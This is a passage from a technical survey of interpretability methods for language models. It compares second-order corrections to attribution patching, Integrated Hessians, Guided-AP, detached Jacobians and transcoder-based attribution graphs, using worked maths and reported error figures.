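| 1 | 0.060 | 0.203 | 0.181 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.042 | 0.245 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.012 | 0.259 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.259 | 0.003 | 0.261 | 0.001 |

The midpoint method is more accurate in every row and needs one backward pass per step instead of two. But a second-order method has an advantage over the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues used, which takes the gradient at the end of each step and has an error proportional to $1/K$.

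### How much the correction helped

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads, with the log-probability of the correct token as the metric. The table gives the top-5 relative error, which is the mean absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time and uses ten points.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
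|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

On the name task in Pythia-410M, a single-step correction more than doubled the error. It had also overcorrected on the sigmoid. Adding a third-order term also failed, but dividing the displacement into smaller steps reduced the error below that of attribution patching.

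Integrating along one head's path gives that head's exact patching effect, so both methods should approach zero error as they use more points. On factual recall, they instead level off at almost the same error, 40.7% and 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 64.4% and 63.9% in Pythia-410M. On the name task in Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of ten even raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.3% to 18.5%. Since the two methods agree with each other but not with the patching result, the path and the patching experiment most likely didn't measure quite the same change. A very abrupt jump between the points could also cause errors, but it would be unlikely to cause the same error in both methods.

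The correction worked better for typical components. In GPT-2 small, one step reduced the median error from 5.1% to 1.3% for heads, from 32.8% to 12.1% for neuron inputs and from 42.1% to 14.2% for the whole residual stream. For neurons patched after their nonlinearity, the correction barely reduced the error, from 4.3% to 4.0% in Pythia-410M. Most of that small error must come from something other than the curvature at the starting point.

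Rankings improved mainly near the top. On the name task, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small moved from 27th under attribution patching to 12th, although its corrected score of 0.40 was still far below its true effect of 0.77. The overlap with the true top 20 rose from 95% to 100%. On Greater-Than, five steps raised the overlap with the true top five from 70% to 83%. The rank correlation over all heads hardly changed on either task.

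Edge scores from five steps also did well on the circuit benchmark *MIB*, with a higher CPR and a lower CMD than both EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings. On the name task in GPT-2 small, their CPR was 2.24, close to the 2.30 that Edin and colleagues report for exact edge patching. In Gemma-2-2B, however, their CPR on that task was only 2.15, compared with 3.29 for EAP-IG.

### What one product can serve

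For a single component, the second-order correction isn't worth computing. Exact patching takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, while the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes. Even if many components share the first backward pass, the second takes more compute than a forward pass.

The correction can therefore save computation only if one HVP serves many components. Suppose we displace all components together and write $\delta_i$ for the displacement of component $i$. One product then gives

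$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top(H\delta)_i=\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j.$$

The first term is the correction for patching component $i$ alone, and the others come from its interactions with components that a patching experiment leaves unchanged. For the AND gate $a_1a_2$ at $(0,0)$, patching either input alone has no effect, so the linear estimates of zero are correct, but the joint correction adds $\tfrac12$ to each. The corrected scores equal the integrated-gradients scores, as they do for any quadratic metric.

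Zhang and colleagues measured the size of these interactions on the name task in Qwen3-8B. For each head, they took the square root of the sum of its squared interaction terms and divided it by the head's own term. The median ratio was 5.8 with 32 heads and 77 with all 1,152. The interactions have different signs, so they may partly cancel in a joint product.

Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all components and reading off each component's part. Some of their timings fit that description. The correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching, and scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small took 5.8 seconds. But for their *MIB* results they corrected edges one at a time, and their accuracy on heads also seems to come from separate products, because five steps agree so closely with integrals along single-head paths. The speed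 and the high accuracy were therefore probably achieved by different procedures.

Their compute comparison with integrated gradients has a similar problem. They treat integrated gradients as infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, but they ran the five-step correction on Llama-3.1-8B, and by their count it takes ten backward passes per head, the same as integrated gradients with ten points. In the nine smaller settings where they compared the two methods at ten passes per head, the five-step correction was better in two and statistically tied in seven.

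To reduce computation, Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the components whose reliability score exceeds a threshold. On the name task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the computation. With a threshold of 0.3, the procedure corrected 7% of components in Pythia-410M and reduced the median error by 10%. In Gemma-2-2B, it corrected 19% and reduced the median error by 30%.

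The reliability score is the second-order term divided by the linear estimate. Computing the score therefore already requires the second-order term, and correcting every component takes no further passes. This makes the score more useful for choosing which components to estimate in several steps or, better, measure exactly than for choosing which ones to correct.

### Integrated Hessians

Second derivatives can also show how inputs interact. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) proposed Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives each input $i$ a score $\phi_i(x)$. This score is itself a function of $x$, so the second application can attribute it to each input $j$.

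Let $x'$ be the baseline and $\delta=x-x'$. For $j\ne i$, the derivative of the score is

$$\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial x_j}(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The factor $\alpha$ comes from the chain rule. The second application of integrated gradients evaluates this derivative at the points $x'+\beta\delta$, where $x_i-x_i'$ becomes $\beta\delta_i$. The result is

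$$\Gamma_{ij}=\delta_i\delta_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}(x'+\alpha\beta\delta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

When $j=i$, the product rule adds a first-order term,

$$\delta_i\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x'+\alpha\beta\delta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

For a quadratic function the Hessian is constant, and $\int\!\!\int\alpha\beta\,d\alpha\,d\beta=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. The second-derivative terms therefore sum to $\tfrac14\delta^\top H\delta$, half of the second-order term in Taylor's theorem. The other half comes from the first-order terms. The gradient at $x'+\alpha\beta\delta$ is $g+\alpha\beta H\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient at $x'$, so these terms sum to

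$$\delta\cdot\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1(g+\alpha\beta H\delta)\,d\alpha\,d\beta=g\cdot\delta+\tfrac14\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The whole matrix sums to $g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, which is the exact change.

Zhang and Wang found that Integrated Hessians had errors 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points higher than their own five-step correction, and they attribute this to the factor $\tfrac14$ on its second-derivative terms. Such a shortfall arises if one adds only those terms to the ordinary linear estimate, which gives $g\cdot\delta+\tfrac14\delta^\top H\delta$, but not if one sums the full Integrated Hessians matrix. The mistake is easy to make because the sum that Janizek and colleagues give for approximating the integral omits the first-order term, which they note can be computed in the same way.

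Their intended use was to find interactions that single scores can't reveal. For example, the function $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero at $(1,1)$, and also at $(0,0)$. Integrated Hessians gives zeros at $(0,0)$ but

$$\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

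at $(1,1)$, where the negative entries show that the inputs work against each other.

The diagonal entries are harder to interpret. Janizek and colleagues call $\Gamma_{ii}$ the main effect of input $i$, meaning what remains after its interactions are subtracted. But for $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, all four entries are $\tfrac14$, so each input gets a main effect even though neither has any effect alone.

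The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with the smooth function $\tfrac1c\ln(1+e^{cx})$, without retraining the model. A smaller $c$ spreads each kink over a wider range, so the integral needs fewer points, but the smoothed network differs more from the original.

### Taylor interactions and jets

A different accounting keeps a function's interactions separate from its effects for single inputs. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the function around a baseline $b$ and group the Taylor terms by the inputs they contain:

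$$f(x)=f(b)+\sum_i\psi(i)+\sum_{|S|>1}J(S).$$

Here $\psi(i)$ collects all terms that contain only input $i$, and $J(S)$ all terms that contain exactly the inputs in the set $S$. One can measure these quantities without derivatives. For two inputs,

$$J(\{1,2\})=f(x_1,x_2)-f(x_1,b_2)-f(b_1,x_2)+f(b_1,b_2).$$

For $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero, both $\psi$ terms are zero at $(1,1)$ and the interaction is 1.

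Deng and colleagues show that 14 attribution methods divide these terms in different ways. Their example is a model that recognizes a study room by computing $3x_{\text{book}}+2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, which equals 5 when all three objects are present. Removing one object at a time, which corresponds to exact patching, gives the book a score of 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, because it credits every object with the whole interaction. Integrated gradients divides the interaction in proportion to the exponents, so the book scores 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each.

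They describe gradient-times-input as keeping only the first-order term for each input. This is true if the gradient is taken at the baseline, where the scores are 3, 0 and 0. At the actual input, the gradient also includes the interaction, and the scores are 5, 2 and 2.

One proposal is that a fair method should divide each interaction among the inputs involved, with nothing left over or counted twice. Integrated gradients meets this requirement but exact patching doesn't, so the requirement, like completeness, is a poor guide for methods that approximate exact patching.

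*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Taylor polynomials to separate the paths through a network. A function's jet of order $k$ is its Taylor polynomial up to order $k$. In a transformer, the input to a layer is a sum of earlier outputs, and the method expands the layer around each of these outputs separately instead of around their sum. It then takes a weighted average of the polynomials, evaluated at the full sum. Doing this throughout a residual network with $L$ blocks gives $2^L$ paths from input to output, plus a remainder.

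For example, suppose a ReLU receives inputs $3$ and $-1$, which sum to $2$, so it outputs $2$. The first-order polynomial around $3$ gives $3+1\cdot(2-3)=2$, and the polynomial around $-1$ gives $0$. Putting all the weight on the first makes the expansion exact. If the inputs were $3$ and $-5$, the sum would be $-2$ and the output $0$, so all the weight would have to go on the second. A ReLU network always has an exact first-order expansion of this kind, but the right weights depend on the input.

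Higher orders don't necessarily reduce the remainder, because a single output can be far from the sum. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the expansion as a way to rewrite the network, not as an approximation that improves with each order. On one sentence, a first-order expansion of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the model's logits. This is weak evidence of accuracy because Chen and colleagues had optimized the weights to reduce the remainder.

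The logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate state, is the zeroth-order case. The first-order version adds the Jacobian of those two operations times the difference between the final and intermediate states.

### Errors that components share

One can measure the errors of the linear estimates and look for a pattern instead of computing curvature. Zhang and colleagues found that many components have errors of the same sign on a given prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

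Their method, Guided-AP, uses this pattern to correct components it never patches. They allowed 256 exact measurements for each layer of 14,336 neurons:

1. Compute the linear estimate for every neuron.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and choose eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and find the median of their errors, with each error equal to the true effect minus the estimate.
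4. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effect for every neuron patched, and add the median error to the estimate for every other neuron.

The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five neurons have errors of −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0.5, the median is −0.01 but the mean is 0.09, and correcting by the mean would make most estimates worse. On the name task, using the median reduced the average error by 17%, compared with only 5% for the mean.

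The sample must also represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the name task in Gemma-2-9B.

In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's mean absolute error was lower than the comparison method's by 17% on the name task, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject-verb agreement. The comparison method used the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and left the others uncorrected. Guided-AP's error was 11–24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% lower in Qwen3-32B.

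A smaller comparison with 30 prompts per task included derivative corrections. The table gives the summed absolute error as a share of the summed true effects and the running time per layer.

| Method | Names: error | Names: time | Facts: error | Facts: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 s | 1.83% | 0.3 s |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 s | 1.73% | 1.3 s |
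| One second-order step for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 s | 1.76% | 18.7 s |
| Four second-order steps for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 s | 1.76% | 131.6 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 s | 1.23% | 1.3 s |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 s | 0% | 53.4 s |

Separate HVPs are too slow to be a good substitute for patching. Four second-order steps for 256 neurons took longer than patching the entire layer exactly. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact measurements run in batches.

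Attribution patching already had an error below 2% in these tests, and both Guided-AP and the comparison method found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Guided-AP is therefore useful mainly to someone who needs accurate values for thousands of small effects. Even then, its benefit depends on the task. To reach an error of 1% on the name task, patching the largest estimates took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact measurements reached 1% faster than Guided-AP did. On factual recall, Guided-AP didn't reach 1%.

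Genuine curvature can give the linear estimates for different neurons errors of the same sign. Suppose many neurons affect the metric only through one later quantity $u$, so that $M=F(u)$, and neuron $i$ changes $u$ by $u_i$. The leading error is then $\tfrac12F''(u)\,u_i^2$, which has the sign of $F''(u)$ for every neuron.

Rounding may be another cause. Every exact effect is calculated by subtracting the same output of the unpatched model, so a rounding error in that output shifts all the effects equally, and the median would include this shift. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final outputs at higher precision but kept their original estimates, the improvement on the name task in Gemma-2-9B fell from 17% to 10%. It returned to 16% when they also recomputed the exact measurements that Guided-AP used. The offset depends partly on numerical precision, but more precise outputs don't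 eliminate it. Running the whole model at higher precision would show how much of the offset comes from rounding.

### Errors that recur across prompts

A component's error also tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues split their calibration prompts in half and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.81 between the heads' errors in the two halves. If an error has the same sign on most prompts, averaging over more of them doesn't remove it from the estimated average effect over a dataset.

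The version of Guided-AP that estimates average effects makes 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts. It computes each measured head's mean error and adds it to that head's average estimate on new prompts, which need no exact measurements. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered 13% and 18% of heads. Using the measured effects directly as averages gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as those of the corrected estimates, because true effects vary more between prompts than the estimation errors do.

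A correction $c$ improves an average with error $e$ only if $|e-c|<|e|$, so $c$ must have the same sign as $e$ and be less than twice as large. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%, probably because the method measures heads on the prompts where their estimates are large, and their errors on those prompts may not be representative of their errors on other prompts. On subject-verb agreement, the correction produced no clear improvement in either model.

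The same calibration can guide the choice of which heads to patch on each new prompt. This requires only the expected size of each head's error, whatever its sign. A head whose errors are large but change sign from prompt to prompt has an average error near zero, yet it is still worth patching. With 16 measurements per prompt, learned selection reduced the error by 12% on the name task in Qwen3-8B, but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B and by about 20% on factual recall in both models. These figures spread the computation used for calibration over 10,000 prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, using the computation to patch the heads with the largest estimates was better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and learned selection was clearly better in none. Where correcting average errors helped, it made up for the computation used in calibration sooner, after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

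Zhang and colleagues also tried calibrating with HVPs. They multiplied each head's displacement by a random sign $z_i$, computed a joint product and multiplied each head's result by the same sign again. If $G_{ij}=\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$, this gives

$$z_i(Gz)_i=G_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}G_{ij}z_iz_j.$$

The interactions average to zero over random signs, which leaves the head's own second-order term, but they are so large that any single product is very noisy. With eight products for each of 50 prompts, the method reduced the error of average effects on factual recall by 46%, less than exact measurements did. It slightly improved the averages on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, which exact measurements had made worse. This is probably because every product covers all the heads, while the exact measurements covered only those with large estimates.

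Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang co-wrote the papers on both the second-order correction and Guided-AP, so the Guided-AP paper isn't an independent test of the correction. Other researchers don't seem to have tested either method yet.

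## Freezing nonlinearities to make one forward pass linear

A transformer becomes exactly linear on one input if we freeze every factor that makes it nonlinear. Normalization multiplies the residual stream by $1/\sigma$, attention multiplies value vectors by attention weights, and a gated MLP multiplies one vector by another. If we record these factors during a forward pass and treat them as constants, only matrix multiplications and additions remain. The frozen map gives the same output as the model on that input, so there is no error to correct, but its derivatives differ from the model's.

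### Exact output, different slope

Take a single gated unit $f(x)=x\,g(x)$. With the sigmoid as $g$, this is Swish, the activation function in Qwen 3 and, as part of a larger gate, in Llama 3. Freezing $g$ at its value for an input $x^*$ gives the linear function $g(x^*)\,x$, which equals $f$ at $x^*$. The true derivative has a second term:

$$f'(x)=g(x)+x\,g'(x).$$

The table compares the two slopes at two inputs.

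| Input | Output | Frozen slope | True slope | Actual change if $x$ rises by 0.1 | Change under the frozen map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.091 | 0.109 | 0.088 |
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.119 | −0.091 | −0.009 | 0.012 |

In both rows, the frozen slope times the input gives the exact output. But for a small change in the input, the frozen map's predicted change in output is 19% too low at 2 and has the wrong sign at −2. The frozen slope is the ratio of output to input, which the modified backward rule for activation functions also uses.

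The ordinary Jacobian, by contrast, predicts small changes correctly, but multiplying it by the input doesn't give a transformer's output, because a transformer isn't homogeneous of degree 1.

Frozen maps that are exact on the same input can also divide the credit differently. At $(2,3)$, the function $\text{Swish}(x_1)\,x_2$ outputs 5.28. If we freeze the Swish factor, the map is $1.762\,x_2$, and $x_2$ gets all the credit. Freezing $x_2$ and the sigmoid instead gives $2.642\,x_1$, which reproduces the same output but assigns all the credit to $x_1$. For any input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ turns $x$ into $y$, whatever network produced $y$, so a frozen map is informative only because it comes from the model's own weights and activations.

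### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computed such maps for whole language models. "Detaching" a value is the programming term for telling the software to treat it as a constant when it differentiates. Golden detached the normalization factors, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each gated activation, then computed the Jacobian of the final embedding, the vector from which the model predicts the next token. This detached Jacobian consists of one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and the output is

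$$y=\sum_i J_i^+x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The formula needs linear layers without biases, which many recent models have. In GPT-2, which has biases, the frozen map would also include a constant.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the detached Jacobian of Qwen 3 14B reproduced the output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision, while the ordinary Jacobian's error was far larger. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it is almost certainly due to rounding. Because the algebra guarantees the match, the result confirms that the code froze the right terms but isn't evidence that these models are close to linear.

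Golden then examined the matrices by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

$$J_i^+=\sum_k S_k\,u_kv_k^\top.$$

Each term measures how much of the input lies along a direction $v_k$ and adds a proportional amount of the direction $u_k$ to the output. The singular value $S_k$ sets the term's strength. A few terms dominated. Golden measured this with the stable rank, $\sum_kS_k^2/S_{\max}^2$, which is 1 when only one term is nonzero. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Squaring reduces the influence of smaller singular values, so values of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.02.

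For the bridge prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the leading output directions decoded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to words from the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", and to some words with no clear connection to it. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicted "only", the decoded words were unintelligible in early layers. By layer 25 they included "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only" became prominent in later layers.

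If each matrix has one dominant term, the output is approximately a weighted sum of the leading $u$ vectors, so some of them must point towards the words the model is about to predict. This makes the finding about the output directions less surprising. The input directions are a better test of whether the map reflects the computation, but the results for them were less clear.

Golden also used the matrices for steering, applying the detached Jacobian computed at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" to the embeddings of another prompt and mixing the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture meaning. But a matrix with one dominant term outputs nearly the same direction for any input, so it would act much like an ordinary steering vector added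 to the activation. The published examples are pilot results, with one prompt for each of three models.

Golden states that the map holds only at the exact input and would be very different a short distance away, but argues that this matters little for language models because real inputs are always tokens, never the points between them. That argument is fair if the aim is to describe one output. It doesn't help with activation patching, where "Mary" replaces "John", because the new name changes the frozen factors and therefore every matrix.

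### Replacing MLPs with transcoders

The detached Jacobian maps the input tokens directly to the output, so it doesn't show the intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used freezing to trace those steps. It froze attention weights and normalization factors but replaced the MLPs with transcoders instead of freezing the gates.

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active features out of a large learned set. This means that one can follow an effect through the layer without differentiating through its neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

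$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ the feature activations and $\hat y^\ell$ the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training minimized the prediction error plus a penalty for active features.

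They trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. When they ran the small model with its MLPs replaced, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial prompts, they kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

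Unlike Golden's method, this requires compute-intensive training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

### Edges and error nodes

A model that gets half its predictions wrong is a poor basis for explaining the original, so they built a local replacement model for each prompt. It freezes the attention weights and normalization factors at their values in the original model and adds the transcoder's error back at every layer and position. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the local model adds a constant 2. Every activation and logit then matches the original on that prompt.

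The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$E_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\,\bar J_\ell\,e_t.$$

The source writes the vector $d_{s,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and the target reads along the direction $e_t$. The matrix $\bar J_\ell$ maps $e_t$ back to layer $\ell$ at the source's position, in a backward pass that treats MLP outputs, attention weights and normalization factors as constants. This matrix sums over every path through attention heads and residual connections. Each step through a head contributes a factor of the attention weight times the head's value and output matrices.

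For example, suppose a source feature has an activation of 4 and one head carries its output to the target with an attention weight of 0.5. If the vector that arrives has a dot product of 0.3 with $e_t$ before this weighting, and we ignore normalization, the edge is $4\times0.5\times0.3=0.6$. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. One backward pass computes all the edges into a target, so the total compute grows in proportion to the number of active features.

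This is gradient-times-activation again, but the direct effects it measures are exactly linear in the local model. Only the feature thresholds remain nonlinear, and a path through several features can cross several thresholds.

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one example, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

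The clearest graphs are for simple completions. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the small model completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's initial, which in turn promote a feature for writing "DAG".

### Pruning a graph and scoring it

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. A node with inputs of 3 and −1 gets 0.75 and 0.25. If $P$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

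$$B=P+P^2+P^3+\dots=(I-P)^{-1}-I.$$

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Influence is measured without regard to sign, so two paths that cancel each other out both count as important.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. The completeness score measures how much of each node's input comes from something other than errors, with more weight for influential nodes, so partly explained nodes get partial credit. It is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", whose next word is "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61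 and the completeness score 0.80. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78.

Shorter paths partly explain the gap between the two replacement scores, since each extra step can add error. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model really does strengthen the signal layer by layer, it misrepresents how that model works, and readers can't tell this from a higher score.

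Pruning lowers the scores because removed nodes count as errors. For another acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes, 0.70 for the default graph of 55 nodes, and 0.58 for a graph of 27 nodes.

In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released a library for finding feature circuits. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organizations have also replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools.

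### Testing the graphs on the original model

All these scores describe the replacement model, which can match the original's activations while working differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. They usually multiplied a group of related features by −1, changed the MLP outputs over a range of layers accordingly, and then ran the remaining layers.

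In Haiku's graph for "36+59=", one path computes the final digit of the sum and others estimate its size. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 disrupted the final-digit path and left the others mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, with the tens digit still correct.

These experiments are a weaker test of the graph than they sound. The researchers kept attention weights at their original values, as in the graph, so the experiments were almost certain to confirm direct edges. Only the indirect effects test the graph. If A excites B and B excites C in the graph, suppressing A should also weaken C. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

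A broader test removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects on later features. These scores, which include indirect paths, also predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges alone did.

The match is much worse for the size of effects over many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original and local replacement models, the responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. Differences then accumulated from layer to layer, especially in magnitude. They suspect the frozen normalization factors are part of the reason. The constant errors probably contribute too. In the earlier example, if a change lowered the MLP's real output from 10 to 5 and the transcoder's prediction from 8 to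 7, the local model would still add the constant error of 2 and get 9 instead of 5.

The graphs are therefore better evidence of which features feed into which others than of how much the output would change if a feature changed. The single gated unit had the same limitation, since its frozen map matched the output but not the slope.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Because attention is frozen, the graph's edges show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. In the graph for the acronym prompt, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend, an effect the graph omits.

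Sometimes the graph leaves out the most important part of the computation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but this explains very little because it doesn't show how the model found that name. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and omits the step in which the model recognized 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

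### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, $x_q^\top W_{QK}x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices and we leave out the constant scaling. If sparse autoencoders write the two streams as $\sum_i a_iv_i$ and $\sum_j b_ju_j$, plus constants and errors, then the score contains

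$$\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,v_i^\top W_{QK}u_j,$$

with one term for each pair of features. The remaining terms involve the constants and errors, and everything together sums exactly to the score. This needs no gradient. It also avoids having to divide a product between its factors, because the credit goes to the pair. The disadvantage is the number of pairs: 100 active features at each position give 10,000 for every head and every two positions.

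Connecting these scores to the graph also requires knowing which heads carry an edge. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each head's share of an edge is then a single term, proportional to its attention weight. But they no longer used transcoders, so effects through MLPs are not linear and the graph uses ordinary gradients for them.

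For "Aunt Sally", the researchers found two steps. Some heads at the first "Sally" attend to the preceding "Aunt", because features for first names match features for titles. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

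They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze attention in the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, probably because the other heads otherwise compensate. An experiment with frozen attention can therefore make a mechanism look more fragile than it is.

On the multiple-choice question, the heads matched features at the end of the prompt with "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Moving the "correct answer" features to another option changed the model's answer. This result supports an explanation that Ameisen and colleagues could only propose.

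The decomposition explains attention scores but not attention weights, which depend on how each score compares with the scores at other positions. A pair of features that adds 3 to one score multiplies that position's weight relative to the others by $e^3$, or about 20. If the same pair adds 3 at every position, the weights don't change, although the pair looks equally important in each score. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for all positions but still have to search them by hand for features that suppress attention elsewhere.

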